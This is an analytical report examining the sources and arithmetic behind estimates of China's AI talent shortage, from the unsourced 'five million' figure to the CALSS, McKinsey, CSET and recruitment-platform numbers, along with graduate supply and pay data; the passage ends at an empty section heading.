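# Estimates of China's AI Talent Shortage and the Five-Million Figure

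## Where does the figure of five million missing AI workers come from?

Chinese ministries, recruitment firms and newspapers have warned for years that China has too few people who can work in artificial intelligence (AI). Their estimates of the shortage range from 300,000 to ten million people. Writers usually trace the most familiar estimate, "more than five million", to *A New Occupation* (2020), a short report by the PRC Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (MOHRSS) on the job prospects of AI engineers. MOHRSS is responsible for employment policy and for the list of occupations that the state recognises, so attributing the number to it makes the number seem much more credible. However, the number is almost three years older than the report, and nobody has published a calculation behind it.

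### What a talent gap measures

A talent gap is the number of workers wanted minus the number available, for a given kind of worker on a given date. The supply-to-demand ratio is the number available divided by the number wanted. If employers want 1,000 engineers and only 100 exist, the gap is 900 and the ratio is 0.1, which the Chinese press writes as 1:10. A published gap G and ratio r therefore imply a total demand of G / (1 − r) and a supply of r times that demand.

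The gap and the ratio both describe the number of people and posts on a given day. Job advertisements are counted over a month or a year, and many are placed only to replace someone who left. CSET, a research centre on security and emerging technology at Georgetown University, published both kinds of figure for the United States in June 2026. It counted 331,445 advertisements for AI development jobs during 2025, and about 519,000 people doing such jobs in March 2026. The number of advertisements doesn't measure a shortage, since many of them presumably ended with someone being hired. Growth in advertisements is an even worse measure, because a gap also depends on how many people are looking for work.

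Estimates also depend on who counts as an AI worker. CSET argued that most counting methods mix three labour markets: people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in some other job, and people whose tasks AI is likely to change. Its own count covers only the first group, the AI development workforce, who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems in roles that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical work. They make up less than 1% of American employment. This group includes a bank's machine-learning engineer but not a loan officer who drafts letters with a chatbot. Including workers like the loan officer can raise an estimate from hundreds of thousands to many millions, even when the counting is accurate.

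### The press reports of 2017

The earliest known report of the figure is Kekenet's *中国人工智能人才缺口超500万 供求比例仅为1比10* (11 August 2017), a bilingual news item for learners of English. It cited unnamed "insiders" who said that China urgently needed more than five million AI professionals, and the headline writer described this need as a gap. Some insiders, also unnamed, put the supply-to-demand ratio at 1:10.

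One set of numbers in the same item had an identifiable source. LinkedIn had counted more than 1.9 million AI professionals worldwide, including 850,000 in the United States and 50,000 in China, which ranked seventh. If the insiders were right, China alone urgently needed over two and a half times as many AI professionals as LinkedIn had found worldwide.

A few months later, Shanghai Daily's *Shortfall of 5 million AI experts* attributed the figure to a named source, the online recruiter dajie.com. The company told reporters that China's gap was five million, including 500,000 "core engineers" with a command of programming and related technologies. It did not describe the other 4.5 million. The occasion was the opening of an online AI college by iFlytek, a large Chinese company that makes speech recognition software. The college had 40,000 participants, and iFlytek expected to train 500,000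 professionals by the end of 2018, the same number as the missing core engineers. Dajie.com was one of iFlytek's training partners, so it was helping to fill the shortage it had reported.

In December 2017 the South China Morning Post printed a third version of the figure. Dai's article, *World's most populous country lacks the one thing it needs to become*, cited a government official as saying that demand for AI professionals might reach five million in a few years. This was a forecast of total demand, whereas dajie.com had given a current shortfall. The 1:10 figure also appeared, but it had changed from a ratio of stocks to a claim that roughly nine out of ten AI positions advertised in mainland China went unfilled.

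Employers' hiring difficulties were real. The programmer whom Dai interviewed had doubled his salary by moving to a start-up eight months earlier, had heard from more than ten recruiters since the start of the year, and regretted not having asked for more. But competition for qualified programmers is consistent with almost any total. Dai put the number of people worldwide with the necessary advanced skills at 300,000, less than a sixth of LinkedIn's world total from the same year. This headcount is unrelated to the estimate of a 300,000 gap in China.

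Fei-Yue Wang, a prominent researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, had seen a report that China had some 50,000 AI workers and was short of five million. In *如何培养人工智能人才*, an essay on how to train such people, Wang (2018) replied that these numbers do not mean much. Wang thought that society was going through a change as large as industrialisation, so the real task was to rebuild education over several generations, and a shortfall of a few million or even tens of millions was the wrong thing to worry about. The essay's opening anecdote is a better argument against headcounts than the one Wang makes. At a trade fair in January 2018, a young expert from an AI company earnestly lectured Wang on "mechanical learning", and a colleague had to explain that the term was "machine learning". The expert had graduated a year earlier in mechanical and civil engineering, and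 it is unclear whether a survey would have counted such a person as an AI worker.

### The ministry's report of April 2020

By early 2020, the five-million figure and the 1:10 ratio were being cited together. On 27 March, Science and Technology Daily's *AI人才培养探索深度融合新模式* (2020), an article about AI teaching at universities, reported a gap of over five million, a ratio of about 1:10 and a serious imbalance between supply and demand. It attributed the calculation to unnamed "relevant education departments". On 30 April, MOHRSS published the same two numbers with nearly the same remark about imbalance, without citing a source.

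MOHRSS's report gives the estimate in a single sentence, which opens with "It is estimated" and includes no source, no method and no date beyond "currently". The sentence appears in the subsection on salaries rather than the earlier one on supply and demand, where a reader would expect it. It directly follows two charts credited to iBeifeng, an online school for IT skills. The five million may also have come from iBeifeng, but nothing in the report confirms this.

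The subsection on supply and demand relies on a *2017 Global AI Talent White Paper*, whose findings don't match the ministry's ratio of 0.1. The number of people seeking AI jobs in China was doubling every year. The white paper combined four indicators (hiring demand, active job seekers, recruitment activity and employment activity) into an index, which showed supply and demand essentially balanced "on the surface". But nearly 30% of the job seekers fell far short of what employers required, because they had little education or only basic programming skills. If 100 people applied for 100 posts and 30 of them were unqualified, the ratio of supply to demand would be 0.7. The index is not a headcount, so 0.7 is only a rough guide, but it would have to be seven times too high for the ministry's ratio to be right. MOHRSS itself read the white paper as evidence of a serious shortage, worst in posts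 such as speech and image recognition, and added that AI specialists take much longer to train than ordinary IT staff, which may all be true even if the ratio is 0.7.

The sentence refers only to "AI talent", but a reader would naturally take the five million to be missing engineers. The report is about "AI engineers and technicians", an occupation that China had officially recognised only in 2019, and the six duties it lists involve researching, designing, integrating and deploying AI systems. That is very close to CSET's AI development workforce. A ministry that has just created an occupation also has some reason to welcome evidence that the country badly needs it.

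The claim that MOHRSS took the figure from the press is an inference. It is based on two unexplained numbers that appeared in both 2017 and 2020, and on wording that the newspaper and the ministry shared in the spring of 2020. An unpublished calculation in some education department could also explain the wording, but it would have had to produce exactly the two numbers that anonymous insiders were already giving out in August 2017.

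### Two checks on the arithmetic

A gap of five million at a supply-to-demand ratio of 1:10 implies a demand of 5.56 million people and a supply of 0.56 million. LinkedIn had found 50,000. At the same ratio, LinkedIn's count implies a demand of 500,000 and a gap of 450,000, less than a tenth of the published figure. The report that Wang saw instead set LinkedIn's 50,000 against a gap of five million, which gives a ratio of about 1:100. The five million, the 1:10 and the 50,000 circulated together in 2017, but they cannot all describe the same group of people. The demand of 500,000 is also dajie.com's number of missing core engineers. Perhaps the 1:10 originally belonged to that narrow group and the five million to a much broader one, and somebody put them together, though this explanation is a guess.

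LinkedIn is weak evidence because it covers China thinly. Kekenet itself reported that most of the country's AI professionals were still in universities and research institutes. For a supply of 0.56 million to be right, LinkedIn would have had to miss about nine in ten AI workers, which is not absurd in China.

The five-million figure is harder to reconcile with wages and the size of the industry. MOHRSS gave monthly AI salaries of around 18,000 yuan in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, and about 13,000 yuan in the lowest-paid group of cities it listed. At 13,000 yuan a month, 5.56 million workers would cost about 867 billion yuan a year. In the same report, MOHRSS forecast that China's core AI industry would exceed 57 billion yuan in 2019. The wage bill would be about 15 times that amount. Even the 0.56 million workers already available, as implied by the ratio, would cost 87 billion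 yuan a year, also more than the forecast. MOHRSS counted 2,167 AI companies in 2018, so a gap of five million would mean roughly 2,300 missing workers per company.

Many AI staff work outside the AI industry, in banks, carmakers, hospitals and the big internet firms, which considerably weakens the comparison. But even if AI companies had spent all 57 billion yuan on salaries, they could have employed only about 365,000 people, leaving more than 93% of the wanted workforce for other employers to hire. Science and Technology Daily gave larger figures, an expected 150 billion yuan for the AI industry in 2020 and over a trillion for the related industries it was meant to stimulate. The wage bill would take up nearly 87% of a trillion yuan.

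Comparison with the United States also shows that a Chinese demand for 5.56 million AI developers in 2020 is not believable. Scaling CSET's figure of 519,000 American AI developers to China's population, which is about four times as large, gives roughly two million. That would be China's entire workforce of AI developers, not the shortfall, at the level the United States had reached by 2026 after several years of very heavy investment.

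There are two ways to defend the five-million figure. One is to treat it as a forecast, as Dai's official did, in which case the 2019 revenue proves little. But MOHRSS wrote "currently", so its statement would still be wrong. The other is to count people who apply AI in other occupations. Five million is then quite possible for a country of China's size, but the salaries, the job description and the 1:10 ratio all describe engineers and would have to be dropped.

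### Repetition since 2020

MOHRSS also forecast that the AI shortage would exceed ten million by 2025 unless China improved its training or turned to "mass production" of talent. It gave no method for this forecast either. Less than three months later, the ministry published a second report with DingTalk, the workplace app of the e-commerce company Alibaba. This report forecast a shortage of ten million by 2025 across *all* the new technology occupations. According to Sixth Tone's *China’s Nascent Tech Sectors Need 10M Workers by 2025, Report Says* (2020), the country would need about five million specialists in the Internet of Things (networked devices), nearly 1.5 million cloud computing engineers and a million drone pilots. If those are part of the ten million, about 2.5 million remain for every other new occupation, from AI and big data to esports. The ministry's two forecasts cannot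 both be right, because the shortage in AI alone cannot be larger than the shortage across a group of occupations that includes AI.

The larger reading proved useful to trainers. In March 2022 the search company Baidu ran an online course for nearly 400 university teachers, and Niu (2022), in *AI人才培养再升级,特色AI师资培训加持百度500万AI人才培养*, introduced it by saying that China's AI talent gap would reach ten million in 2025. Baidu had pledged to train five million AI people and reported nearly two million so far. Two million would be more than three times the entire supply that the ministry's numbers imply for 2020, so either the gap had changed a great deal or "trained" meant something modest. The details suggest the second explanation. Since 2018 Baidu had trained over 3,000 teachers and, through the courses they helped to open, some tens of thousands of enrolled students. The rest of the two million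 must have come from lighter contact such as online materials and competitions. Baidu also has a commercial interest in the training, since it builds its courses around PaddlePaddle, its own software for developing AI models.

Nobody seems to have checked the forecast when 2025 came. In February, *China faces talent shortage amid DeepSeek-fuelled AI jobs surge* (Ng and Lim, 2025) repeated it along with the five-million figure and the 1:10 ratio, and made clear that all three dated from 2020. The article also quoted Zeng Xiangquan, an employment researcher at Renmin University in Beijing, who thought the gap might close within five to ten years. By July, five million was back in the headlines, now presented as news. *China's AI Talent Shortage Tops Five Million, Report Says* (Lin, 2025) credited the number to a new report from the research institute of Liepin, a recruitment platform.

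Liepin probably did not measure the five million itself. The other findings Lin lists are growth rates: demand for AI professionals rose 37% on the year before, and demand for robotics and algorithm engineers rose by more than 50%. Three days earlier, GMT8 Press' *AI talent gap exceeds 5 million* (2025) gave the figure in its headline next to a count of new AI degree programmes, but described the Liepin report only in terms of which jobs were growing fastest. The best clue is Liepin's practice earlier that year. The Liepin Big Data Research Institute's *2025 AI 技术人才供需洞察报告* (2025), which covers job data up to January, puts the national gap at four million "to 2023" and attributes that number to "public data". As a recruitment company, Liepin also has little reason to look for a smaller number. The institute itself measured the make-up of the posts and candidates on Liepin's platform, along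 with a scarcity index on which anything above 1 means that demand exceeds supply. AI technical jobs scored 3.24, which is good evidence of a tight market among Liepin's clients but cannot be converted into a national total without knowing what share of China's AI jobs passes through Liepin.

The figure appeared again a year later in ITBear's *2026世界人工智能大会* (2026), a dispatch from the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It cited Liepin's newest study, which put the gap at more than five million and the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan. According to ifeng's *AI人才争夺战进入“软硬融合”时代* (2026), Liepin based the study on postings and applications on its platform in the first half of 2026, and its scarcity index for algorithm engineers was 2.64. The industry was now 21 times the size of the one MOHRSS described in 2020. Analysts may well have broadened their definition of the industry since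 then, but it would be strange for the shortage to stay at the same round number while the industry grew so much.

In August 2026 Huabo Consulting (2026), which advises companies on staffing, still called the five-million gap and the 1:10 ratio the most widely cited totals. It described them as the ministry's calculation, although the ministry had not claimed to have calculated them. Huabo also cited a ratio of 3.5 technical AI posts per applicant from a government briefing in March 2026. At that ratio, a gap of five million would require a supply of two million people, nearly four times the supply that the same gap implies at 1:10. Huabo recommended using gap figures for the specific kinds of skill that employers lack instead of the totals.

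## How do other estimates arrive at 300,000 or four million?

Huabo prefers figures for specific skills to national totals, and such figures have existed since June 2020, when the Talent Exchange Center of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) compared supply with demand for each role. Two headcounts followed, one of up to 300,000 from a government think tank in 2022 and one of four million from the consultancy McKinsey in 2023. The two do not contradict each other, because they cover different people at different dates.

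### Shortages in some jobs, surpluses in others

The MIIT Talent Exchange Center's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Talent Development Report* (2020) used job advertisements and surveys. In *China's AI Workforce*, a CSET study, Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues (2022) report that the center collected some of the data itself and got the rest from the recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin. There were 0.23 machine learning engineers for every post, 0.2 engineers in natural language processing (software that handles human language), 0.09 in computer vision and 0.08 in speech. The center defined a critical shortage as any ratio below 0.4, and AI chip engineers were just under that threshold at 0.37.

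Other jobs had several times as many candidates as posts. The *China Artificial Intelligence Talent Training Report* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reprinted the center's ratios, which were 7.14 people per post in sales, 4.52 for product managers and 3.44 for senior managers. Posts that needed practical skills were almost in balance, at 0.98. The ratio was 0.45 for high-end technical posts, 0.17 for application development and 0.13 for algorithm research.

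These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 1:10 ratio (0.1) that MOHRSS had published a few weeks earlier. The ratio for the whole market is the average of the ratios for each type of job, weighted by the number of posts, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them, 0.13. If just 5% of posts were in sales and the rest in algorithm research, the overall ratio would be 0.48. The center may have counted some people under several types of job, which would make the true average lower, but 1:10 still looks like a ratio for the scarcest specialists rather than for AI workers in general.

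The center's preface mentions a large shortfall but gives no headcount, and one can't be calculated from the ratios alone. A ratio of 0.23 could mean 23 engineers for 100 posts or 230,000 for a million. Zhang and colleagues took their total from MOHRSS instead. They also credit one of their charts to a web article from July 2019, nine months before the ministry's report, whose title already put the gap above five million.

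### The think tank's 300,000

The lowest headcount estimate of the shortage comes from the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security (CALSS), MOHRSS's research institute. According to the South China Morning Post's *China struggles to quench its thirst for AI talent amid ChatGPT frenzy*, CALSS reported in October 2022 that nearly one million people worked in AI and that the shortage could be as large as 300,000. That upper figure is 6% of the five million that the ministry had announced two and a half years before.

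CALSS took its figure of a million workers from a 2021 Ministry of Education survey, which put the AI workforce in industry at about 948,800. Liu Yongkui, a CALSS researcher, gave the survey as the source in a slide presentation in November 2023. Of these workers, 68.2% had a bachelor's degree, 22.4% a junior college diploma, 9.3% a master's and only 0.1%, or about 950 people, a doctorate. The same slides list 509 AI faculty members at just nine Chinese institutions, so the survey almost certainly left out academic researchers. The 0.1% may be too low even for industry, since 0.9% of the AI job seekers in a recruitment database that Liu also used had doctorates.

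The 300,000 is harder to trace. Liu's demand data come from recruitment platforms and show how AI posts divide by industry, region and type of work, but give no total. The categories are also strange. "Platform architecture" makes up 96.2% of new AI posts, while algorithm development has 1.3% and research and development 0.5%. It is difficult to see how these data could produce a shortage in chip development, machine learning and natural language processing, the fields that the South China Morning Post named. But those are the first three technical fields in the MIIT center's ratios, in the same order. CALSS may have taken its shortage from the center's report or the data behind it, though the matching order is weak evidence.

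Whatever its origin, the figure is consistent with the workforce count. Together they imply demand for about 1.25 million people and a supply-to-demand ratio of 0.76. At that ratio, employers would struggle to fill some jobs, which is also what the MIIT center found.

### McKinsey's forecast for 2030

McKinsey's *How businesses can close China’s AI talent gap*, published in May 2023, forecast that demand for people who can build AI products would rise from one million to six million by 2030. Universities in China and abroad, together with the existing "top-tier talent", would supply about two million, leaving a gap of four million. To reach six million by 2030, demand would have to grow about 25% a year from 2022, or 29% a year from 2023.

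A shorter McKinsey page, *China’s AI talent gap*, lists LinkedIn, a report by iSoftStone and iResearch, China's Ministry of Education, UNESCO and a world university ranking as its sources for demand. Its sources for supply are China's National Bureau of Statistics and McKinsey's own analysis. The two lists may be swapped, because a university ranking is an odd source for how many engineers companies will want. The forecast assumes that companies will race to capture more than $1 trillion of potential value from AI, and they will need fewer people if they capture less.

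McKinsey defines AI talent broadly. Its seven skill areas are customer experience, cloud computing, automation, platforms and products, data management, cybersecurity and privacy, and DevOps, a way of organising software development so that teams can release changes quickly. Machine learning and generative AI appear under automation. The cloud skills include Kubernetes and Docker, two tools for running software of any kind, and the security skills include knowledge of data protection law. Companies need people with these skills to put AI products into service, but most of these people would fall outside CSET's AI development workforce unless their job required specialised AI knowledge.

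According to the article, only 8% of China's AI talent had advanced AI skills such as machine learning, or about 80,000 people by McKinsey's count. If the same share applied to the gap in 2030, China would be short of 320,000 people with advanced skills and 3.7 million without them. The share would presumably rise by 2030, so 320,000 is probably too low, and its closeness to the CALSS figure is a coincidence.

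McKinsey's supply estimate of two million covers graduates and existing specialists, but it also leaves out most of the ways companies normally respond to a shortage. The article advises companies to retrain staff, outsource work and buy firms that have the right people, all of which would reduce the gap. One manufacturer turned more than 200 employees into "analytics translators", who find business uses for AI, with half-day weekly lectures over two to three months and some training on the job. That skill is on McKinsey's list, so the four million includes people who need a few months of part-time training as well as machine learning researchers, whose shortage is a much bigger problem.

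Others often repeat McKinsey's forecast of four million without its date, 2030. Liepin's four million "to 2023" may be the same forecast with the year of publication in place of 2030.

### The same adverts under different definitions

The CSET study by Gehlhaus and colleagues applies several definitions to one set of data. AMPLYFI, a machine learning company that worked with CSET, collected 10.1 million job adverts from four Chinese job boards between February and July 2021. Removing duplicates left 6.8 million, which a computer model sorted by occupation.

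CSET's broadest definition included 54 occupations whose members could work on an AI product with minor training. It covered 2.1 million adverts, 31% of the total, including some for purchasing agents and legal compliance officers. Restricting the count to technical occupations left 955,000, including adverts for electrical engineers, web developers and IT support staff. The first of CSET's two technical groups, mostly computing and mathematical jobs such as software developer and database administrator, accounted for 364,358. Only 36,198 of those contained an AI keyword such as "machine learning" or "computer vision", so the broadest count is 58 times the narrowest.

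Keywords don't conclusively identify AI jobs either. Another 22,031 adverts in the second technical group, largely for engineers and scientists, contained a keyword, but more than half of these mentioned "robotics", which could mean maintaining factory robots. The phrase "machine learning" appeared in only 10,111 adverts in the first group and 433 in the second.

The five-million figure implies 5.56 million AI posts, filled and unfilled. That is nearly six times the number of technical adverts in the sample, and 82% of all adverts in it. The sample covers only part of the market, so shares make a fairer comparison than totals. Technical adverts with an AI keyword made up 0.86% of the sample. If that share held nationally, five million AI vacancies would imply about 585 million vacancies of all kinds, which is absurd. The implied total would be 36 million if all technical occupations counted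 as AI jobs, and 16 million under CSET's broadest definition. Five million becomes conceivable only as the definition expands to include people who have little to do with AI.

Gehlhaus and colleagues acknowledge serious limits in the study. About 95% of the adverts came from a single site, 51Job. All were still online in 2021, but some dated from as early as September 2016, so they don't show demand in a single year. Nearly 80% were for jobs that required five years' experience or less, probably because employers find senior people through referrals, recruiters and personal connections. The model also missed some technical jobs. The last two problems make the technical count too low. But 51Job is a leading site for technical jobs, so the share of AI adverts across the whole economy is probably lower than in the sample. And since the study didn't measure supply, it can't be used to estimate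 a talent gap under any definition.

### What recruitment platforms can measure

Platforms such as Maimai and Liepin do have data on both job seekers and openings, at least among their own users, but duplicate adverts can make their ratios of candidates to jobs misleading. About a third of the adverts that AMPLYFI collected were duplicates, either because its software had downloaded a page twice or because employers had listed or edited the same job several times. If 50 engineers are looking for work and 50 jobs are open, but each job is advertised three times, a platform that counts adverts will report a ratio of 0.33. That is a critical shortage by the MIIT center's standard, even though there is a candidate for every job.

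Multiple applications have the opposite effect. China Daily (2025) reported that Zhaopin, another platform, had an average of 68 applicants for each AI product manager opening. If each candidate applied for 50 such jobs, there would be only 1.36 candidates per job.

Counting people who already have jobs as supply causes a subtler problem. In July 2025, 41.1% of employees at China's top AI companies had marked themselves "open to opportunities" on Maimai, according to *AI talent mobility seen in high gear* (Li, 2025). A platform may reasonably count them as supply, since its clients can hire them. But an engineer who moves from one AI company to another fills one post and usually leaves another empty. The platform's ratio can therefore improve when more people want to move, even if the country has no more engineers.

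Ratios from different platforms are not comparable. In 2020 the MIIT center put the supply of engineers per post at 0.09 in computer vision and 0.08 in speech. Two years later Maimai put them at 0.38 and 0.49, according to BestHub's *Why China’s AI Talent Shortage Drives Sky‑High Salaries in 2022*. The speech ratio could hardly have grown sixfold in two years, so most of the difference presumably comes from how each source counts. Platform data are better suited to ranking jobs by scarcity and to tracking one kind of job over time with a constant method.

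In Maimai's ranking for January to October 2024, cloud computing was the tightest market, with a ratio of 0.27, followed by search algorithms at 0.39 (The Korea Times, 2024). The scarcest "AI" skill may therefore not be AI in the narrow sense. In 2025 Huanqiu applied the 0.27 to deep learning as well and placed it next to McKinsey's four million. The two numbers are hardly comparable, because the ratio describes users of one website and the four million is a national forecast for 2030.

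For 2026, the best platform figure is Liepin's scarcity index of 2.64 for algorithm engineers. If the index is simply demand divided by supply, that equals a supply-to-demand ratio of 0.38. The 3.5 technical posts per applicant from the government briefing in March give 0.29. Both are below 0.4, so employers still can't easily find technical staff. PwC (2026) suggests one reason why having many applicants may not help: the skills employers want are changing twice as fast in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. But many of those jobs don't involve developing AI, so PwC's finding can't be used to estimate the number of missing developers.

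### The official recipe for a talent gap

MIIT knew of problems with such forecasts before its center published the ratios. In its April 2020 plan for forecasting industrial talent needs, the ministry admitted that the concepts were not clear enough, the data not solid enough and the analytical framework not scientific enough. Guangzhou's labour bureau similarly criticized existing lists of scarce occupations for unrepresentative samples, old data and inconsistent statistical standards. MIIT planned to combine official statistics with data from schools and large recruitment platforms by 2022, and it put the forecasting office inside the Talent Exchange Center.

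The plan came with a guide for forecasters, which gives these formulas:

- Output per worker = industry output / number of workers.
- Demand in a future year = forecast output / forecast output per worker.
- Supply from universities and colleges = graduates in relevant subjects × share who enter the industry.

The demand formula needs forecasts of both output and output per worker, and their errors multiply. Suppose an industry will need one million people and have 800,000. A forecaster who puts output 20% too high and output per worker 20% too low will predict a demand of 1.5 million and a gap of 700,000, three and a half times the real gap of 200,000.

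The supply formula gives the flow of new graduates, while the demand formula gives the whole workforce. To calculate a shortage, a forecaster first has to add to the supply figure the people already in the industry and those who join from other fields, then subtract those who leave. The guide has no formula for this step, and skipping it produces an enormous apparent shortage in almost any industry.

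The guide's first formula allows a rough test of the headcounts. Liu's slides put the AI industry's 2021 output at 404.1 billion yuan. That is about 324,000 yuan per worker for the 1.25 million workers that CALSS's figures imply, well above the annual salaries of 156,000 to 216,000 yuan based on MOHRSS's monthly figures. If there were 5.56 million workers, output would be about 73,000 yuan each, less than half the lowest of those salaries.

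The test depends on the output figure, which is unstable. In Liu's chart, output rises from 33.9 billion yuan in 2018 to 263.5 billion in 2019, almost certainly because the compilers changed the definition of the industry. The 2019 figure is more than four times MOHRSS's forecast for that year. With it, the wage bill implied by the five-million figure would be about three times the industry's output instead of 15 times, which is still impossible unless most of the workers have jobs in other industries.

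### The estimates side by side

The table gives the ratios and advert counts as published.

| Year | Source | Who counts | Method | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Dajie.com | AI professionals, including 500,000 "core engineers" | Not described | Gap of 5 million |
| April 2020 | MOHRSS | AI talent, in a report on engineers and technicians | Not described | Gap of over 5 million; over 10 million by 2025 |
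| June 2020 | MIIT Talent Exchange Center | AI staff by role | Job adverts and surveys | Ratios from 0.08 (speech) to 7.14 (sales) |
| July 2020 | MOHRSS and DingTalk, in Sixth Tone | All new technology occupations | Forecast | Gap of 10 million by 2025 |
| 2022 | CALSS, in South China Morning Post | AI workers in industry | Education ministry survey for the workforce; origin of the gap unclear | Gap of up to 300,000 |
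| 2022 | Gehlhaus and colleagues | Four definitions, from AI keywords to 54 occupations | 6.8 million job adverts | 36,198 to 2.1 million adverts |
| 2023 | McKinsey | People who build AI products, including cloud, DevOps and security staff | Forecast of demand and supply | Gap of 4 million by 2030 |
| 2024 | Maimai, in The Korea Times | Platform users and posts | Supply-to-demand ratio | 0.27 (cloud), 0.39 (search algorithms) |
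| 2025 | Liepin, in Lin | AI workers | Not described for the total | Gap of over 5 million |
| 2026 | Liepin | Algorithm engineers on its platform | Postings and applications | Scarcity index of 2.64 |

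## Do graduate numbers and the job market fit a shortage of millions?

China's universities would need decades to supply five million AI workers. If the country were short of that many, almost anyone with a suitable degree would find work quickly, but many AI employers had large numbers of applicants to choose from in 2025 and 2026. Only a small group of specialists was as scarce as the five-million figure implies for AI workers in general.

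### The spread of the AI major

China's Ministry of Education approved the first 35 universities to teach AI as an undergraduate major in 2018. Published counts rose to 440 in 2022 and more than 500 in March 2025 (Xinhua, 2025). By 2026 the ministry's data showed more than 600 (Zou, 2026, *Universities cater to AI study demand*).

These counts exaggerate the growth in supply. Xinhua's count includes universities that had set up an AI school, which does not necessarily mean they added a new major. Zou also cites MyCOS, an education research institute, which found that universities often create AI schools by merging their existing computer science, big data and automation programmes. A student who studies AI instead of automation does not add to the total number of engineers.

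New programmes also take at least four years after approval to produce graduates, so the class of 2026 came from at most about 440 universities. In April 2025 the Chinese government published a list of new programmes that included a four-year AI degree at Beijing Forestry University, whose first students can't finish before 2029. The ministry's latest list, from April 2026, added 38 new majors, including AI for business and embodied intelligence (AI for robots and other physical machines). According to Zou's *38 new majors added in cutting-edge fields* (2026), universities could admit students to them that same year. Those students will graduate in 2030, the year for which McKinsey forecast the gap.

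Elite universities plan to add more than 100,000 undergraduate places between 2026 and 2030, Huanqiu reported. The places cover all subjects, but even if they all went to AI students, 100,000 would be only 2% of five million.

### How many people graduate

The best official figure for graduates comes from a Ministry of Education briefing on 10 April 2026, reported by Chen (2026) in *教育部:智能科学与技术一级学科硕博士授权点已近2000个*. Zhou Dawang, head of the ministry's science and information technology department, said China had nearly 2,000 master's and doctoral programmes related to intelligence science and technology, a graduate discipline that the ministry created in 2022. He put enrolment at over 600,000 and graduates at nearly 100,000 a year.

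These figures may include undergraduates, since they work out at 300 students per programme, which is a lot for a master's or doctoral programme. Enrolment is six times the yearly number of graduates, although most degrees take three or four years, so the newer classes must be larger than the ones now graduating. If a degree takes four years and enrolment stays at 600,000, the number of graduates should rise to about 150,000 a year.

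Vocational colleges add an unknown number of technicians. In May 2025, the Ministry of Education's white paper on smart education counted 866 colleges with majors such as AI technology and application. Few of their graduates are likely to qualify for the algorithm jobs that employers find hardest to fill.

### Years to close each gap

Figures for the AI major alone are harder to find, so the table assumes that each of 440 universities graduates 100 AI students a year. It also assumes a round 500,000 graduates a year from all computing degrees. Only the middle column uses a published number.

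| Gap | AI major: 44,000 a year (assumed) | AI-related degrees: 100,000 a year (ministry) | All computing: 500,000 a year (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 114 years | 50 years | 10 years |
| 4 million | 91 years | 40 years | 8 years |
| 300,000 | 7 years | 3 years | 7 months |

The calculation assumes that every graduate is good enough, takes an AI job in China and stays in it, that demand doesn't grow, and that nobody moves into AI from another field. If the true number of computing graduates is a million, the figures in the last column halve.

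The last assumption is false. Most people in AI jobs have degrees in other subjects, and the four most common on Liepin's platform are computer science, software engineering, electronic information and mechanical engineering. If 200,000 experienced engineers retrained each year in addition to the ministry's 100,000 graduates, a shortage of five million would take 17 years to fill, a shortage of four million 13 years, and a shortage of 300,000 one year.

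Growing demand, by contrast, would make the gap take longer to fill. McKinsey forecasts about 625,000 new posts a year between 2022 and 2030. Its gap of four million already allows for future graduates, so the 40 years in the table would only start in 2030. In 2022, CALSS estimated a gap of 300,000, which graduates could have filled by 2025 if demand had stayed the same and employers had wanted them.

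The Ministry of Education counted 3.77 million junior college graduates across all subjects in 2020, too few to fill five million posts even if all of them took AI jobs. A shortage can be real and still take 50 years to close. But if the shortage is real and graduates are filling it slowly, employers should still be desperate to hire them, which job-market data can test.

### What employers pay

Pay is the best evidence for a shortage. Between February 2024 and January 2025, 31% of AI technical posts on Liepin offered more than 500,000 yuan a year, compared with 5% of all posts, according to the Liepin Big Data Research Institute. Jiemian's *China's AI hiring boom sees surge in non-technical roles* reported that more than half of entry-level AI roles on Maimai offered over 50,000 yuan a month. At a job fair in Guangzhou, the founder of a brain-computer interface company told Xinhua that the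 company had no upper limit on hiring and was offering algorithm engineers up to 700,000 yuan a year plus a free flat.

Average pay is much lower. Zhaopin put it at about 21,400 yuan a month for algorithm engineers in the first three quarters of 2025, according to China Policy's *surge in AI related employment*. The labour ministry's 2020 report gave about 18,000 yuan in the best-paid cities and 13,000 in the worst-paid. Pay therefore rose by between 19% and 65% in roughly five years, depending on which cities are compared, though the two sources may also define the job differently. Pay would presumably have risen further if companies had ten posts for every engineer, but the increase could still reflect a tight market.

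Data labellers, who prepare the examples AI models learn from, earned only about 6,479 yuan a month. Job postings for them on Zhaopin grew by more than 50% in the year to February 2025, but pay stayed low because office and customer service staff can easily move into the job.

### Applicants and openings

In the first three quarters of 2025, AI job postings on Zhaopin rose 3% from a year earlier while the number of job seekers rose 39%, so the number of job seekers per posting rose about 35%. There could still be a shortage, because if there had been only 0.1 job seekers per posting a year earlier, there would now be 0.135.

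The number of applications is stronger evidence against a ratio of one candidate for every ten posts. At that ratio, each candidate would have to apply for 680 posts to produce Zhaopin's average of 68 applicants per opening for AI product managers. A start-up in Chengdu told China Daily that it received roughly 800 résumés per post, which would require 8,000 applications from each candidate if the company were typical. These cases rule out a 1:10 ratio for AI workers in general, but not a shortage of algorithm engineers, because product managers were already in surplus in 2020 and the start-up builds applications instead of programming models.

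*Demand for AI talent drives new employment opportunities, sectors* (Li, 2025) reports a 543% increase in Maimai's postings for January to October, compared with Zhaopin's 3% for almost the same months. Jiemian reported that Maimai's AI postings had risen more than tenfold from January to July, which is hard to reconcile even with the 543% figure. The platforms probably define AI jobs differently, and Maimai may have gained new clients or changed its categories. Neither platform's growth rate can safely be applied to China as a whole.

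Applications on Maimai grew about elevenfold, even faster than postings. Caixin's *China’s AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025) described job seekers flooding into the sector. Webull reported Maimai's ratio of 2.23 candidates per post, but that figure covers the whole "new economy", including ordinary internet companies. In search algorithms, there were still five jobs for every two candidates.

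PwC's longer series helps explain why both employers and job seekers can complain. AI postings in mainland China grew quickly in 2021 and 2022, then fell sharply in 2023 as companies shifted from expanding to cutting costs. PwC found that postings were still far below the peak in 2025, although their share of all postings was recovering. Postings can rise by a large percentage from such a low level and still leave many people looking for work.

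### What happens to graduates

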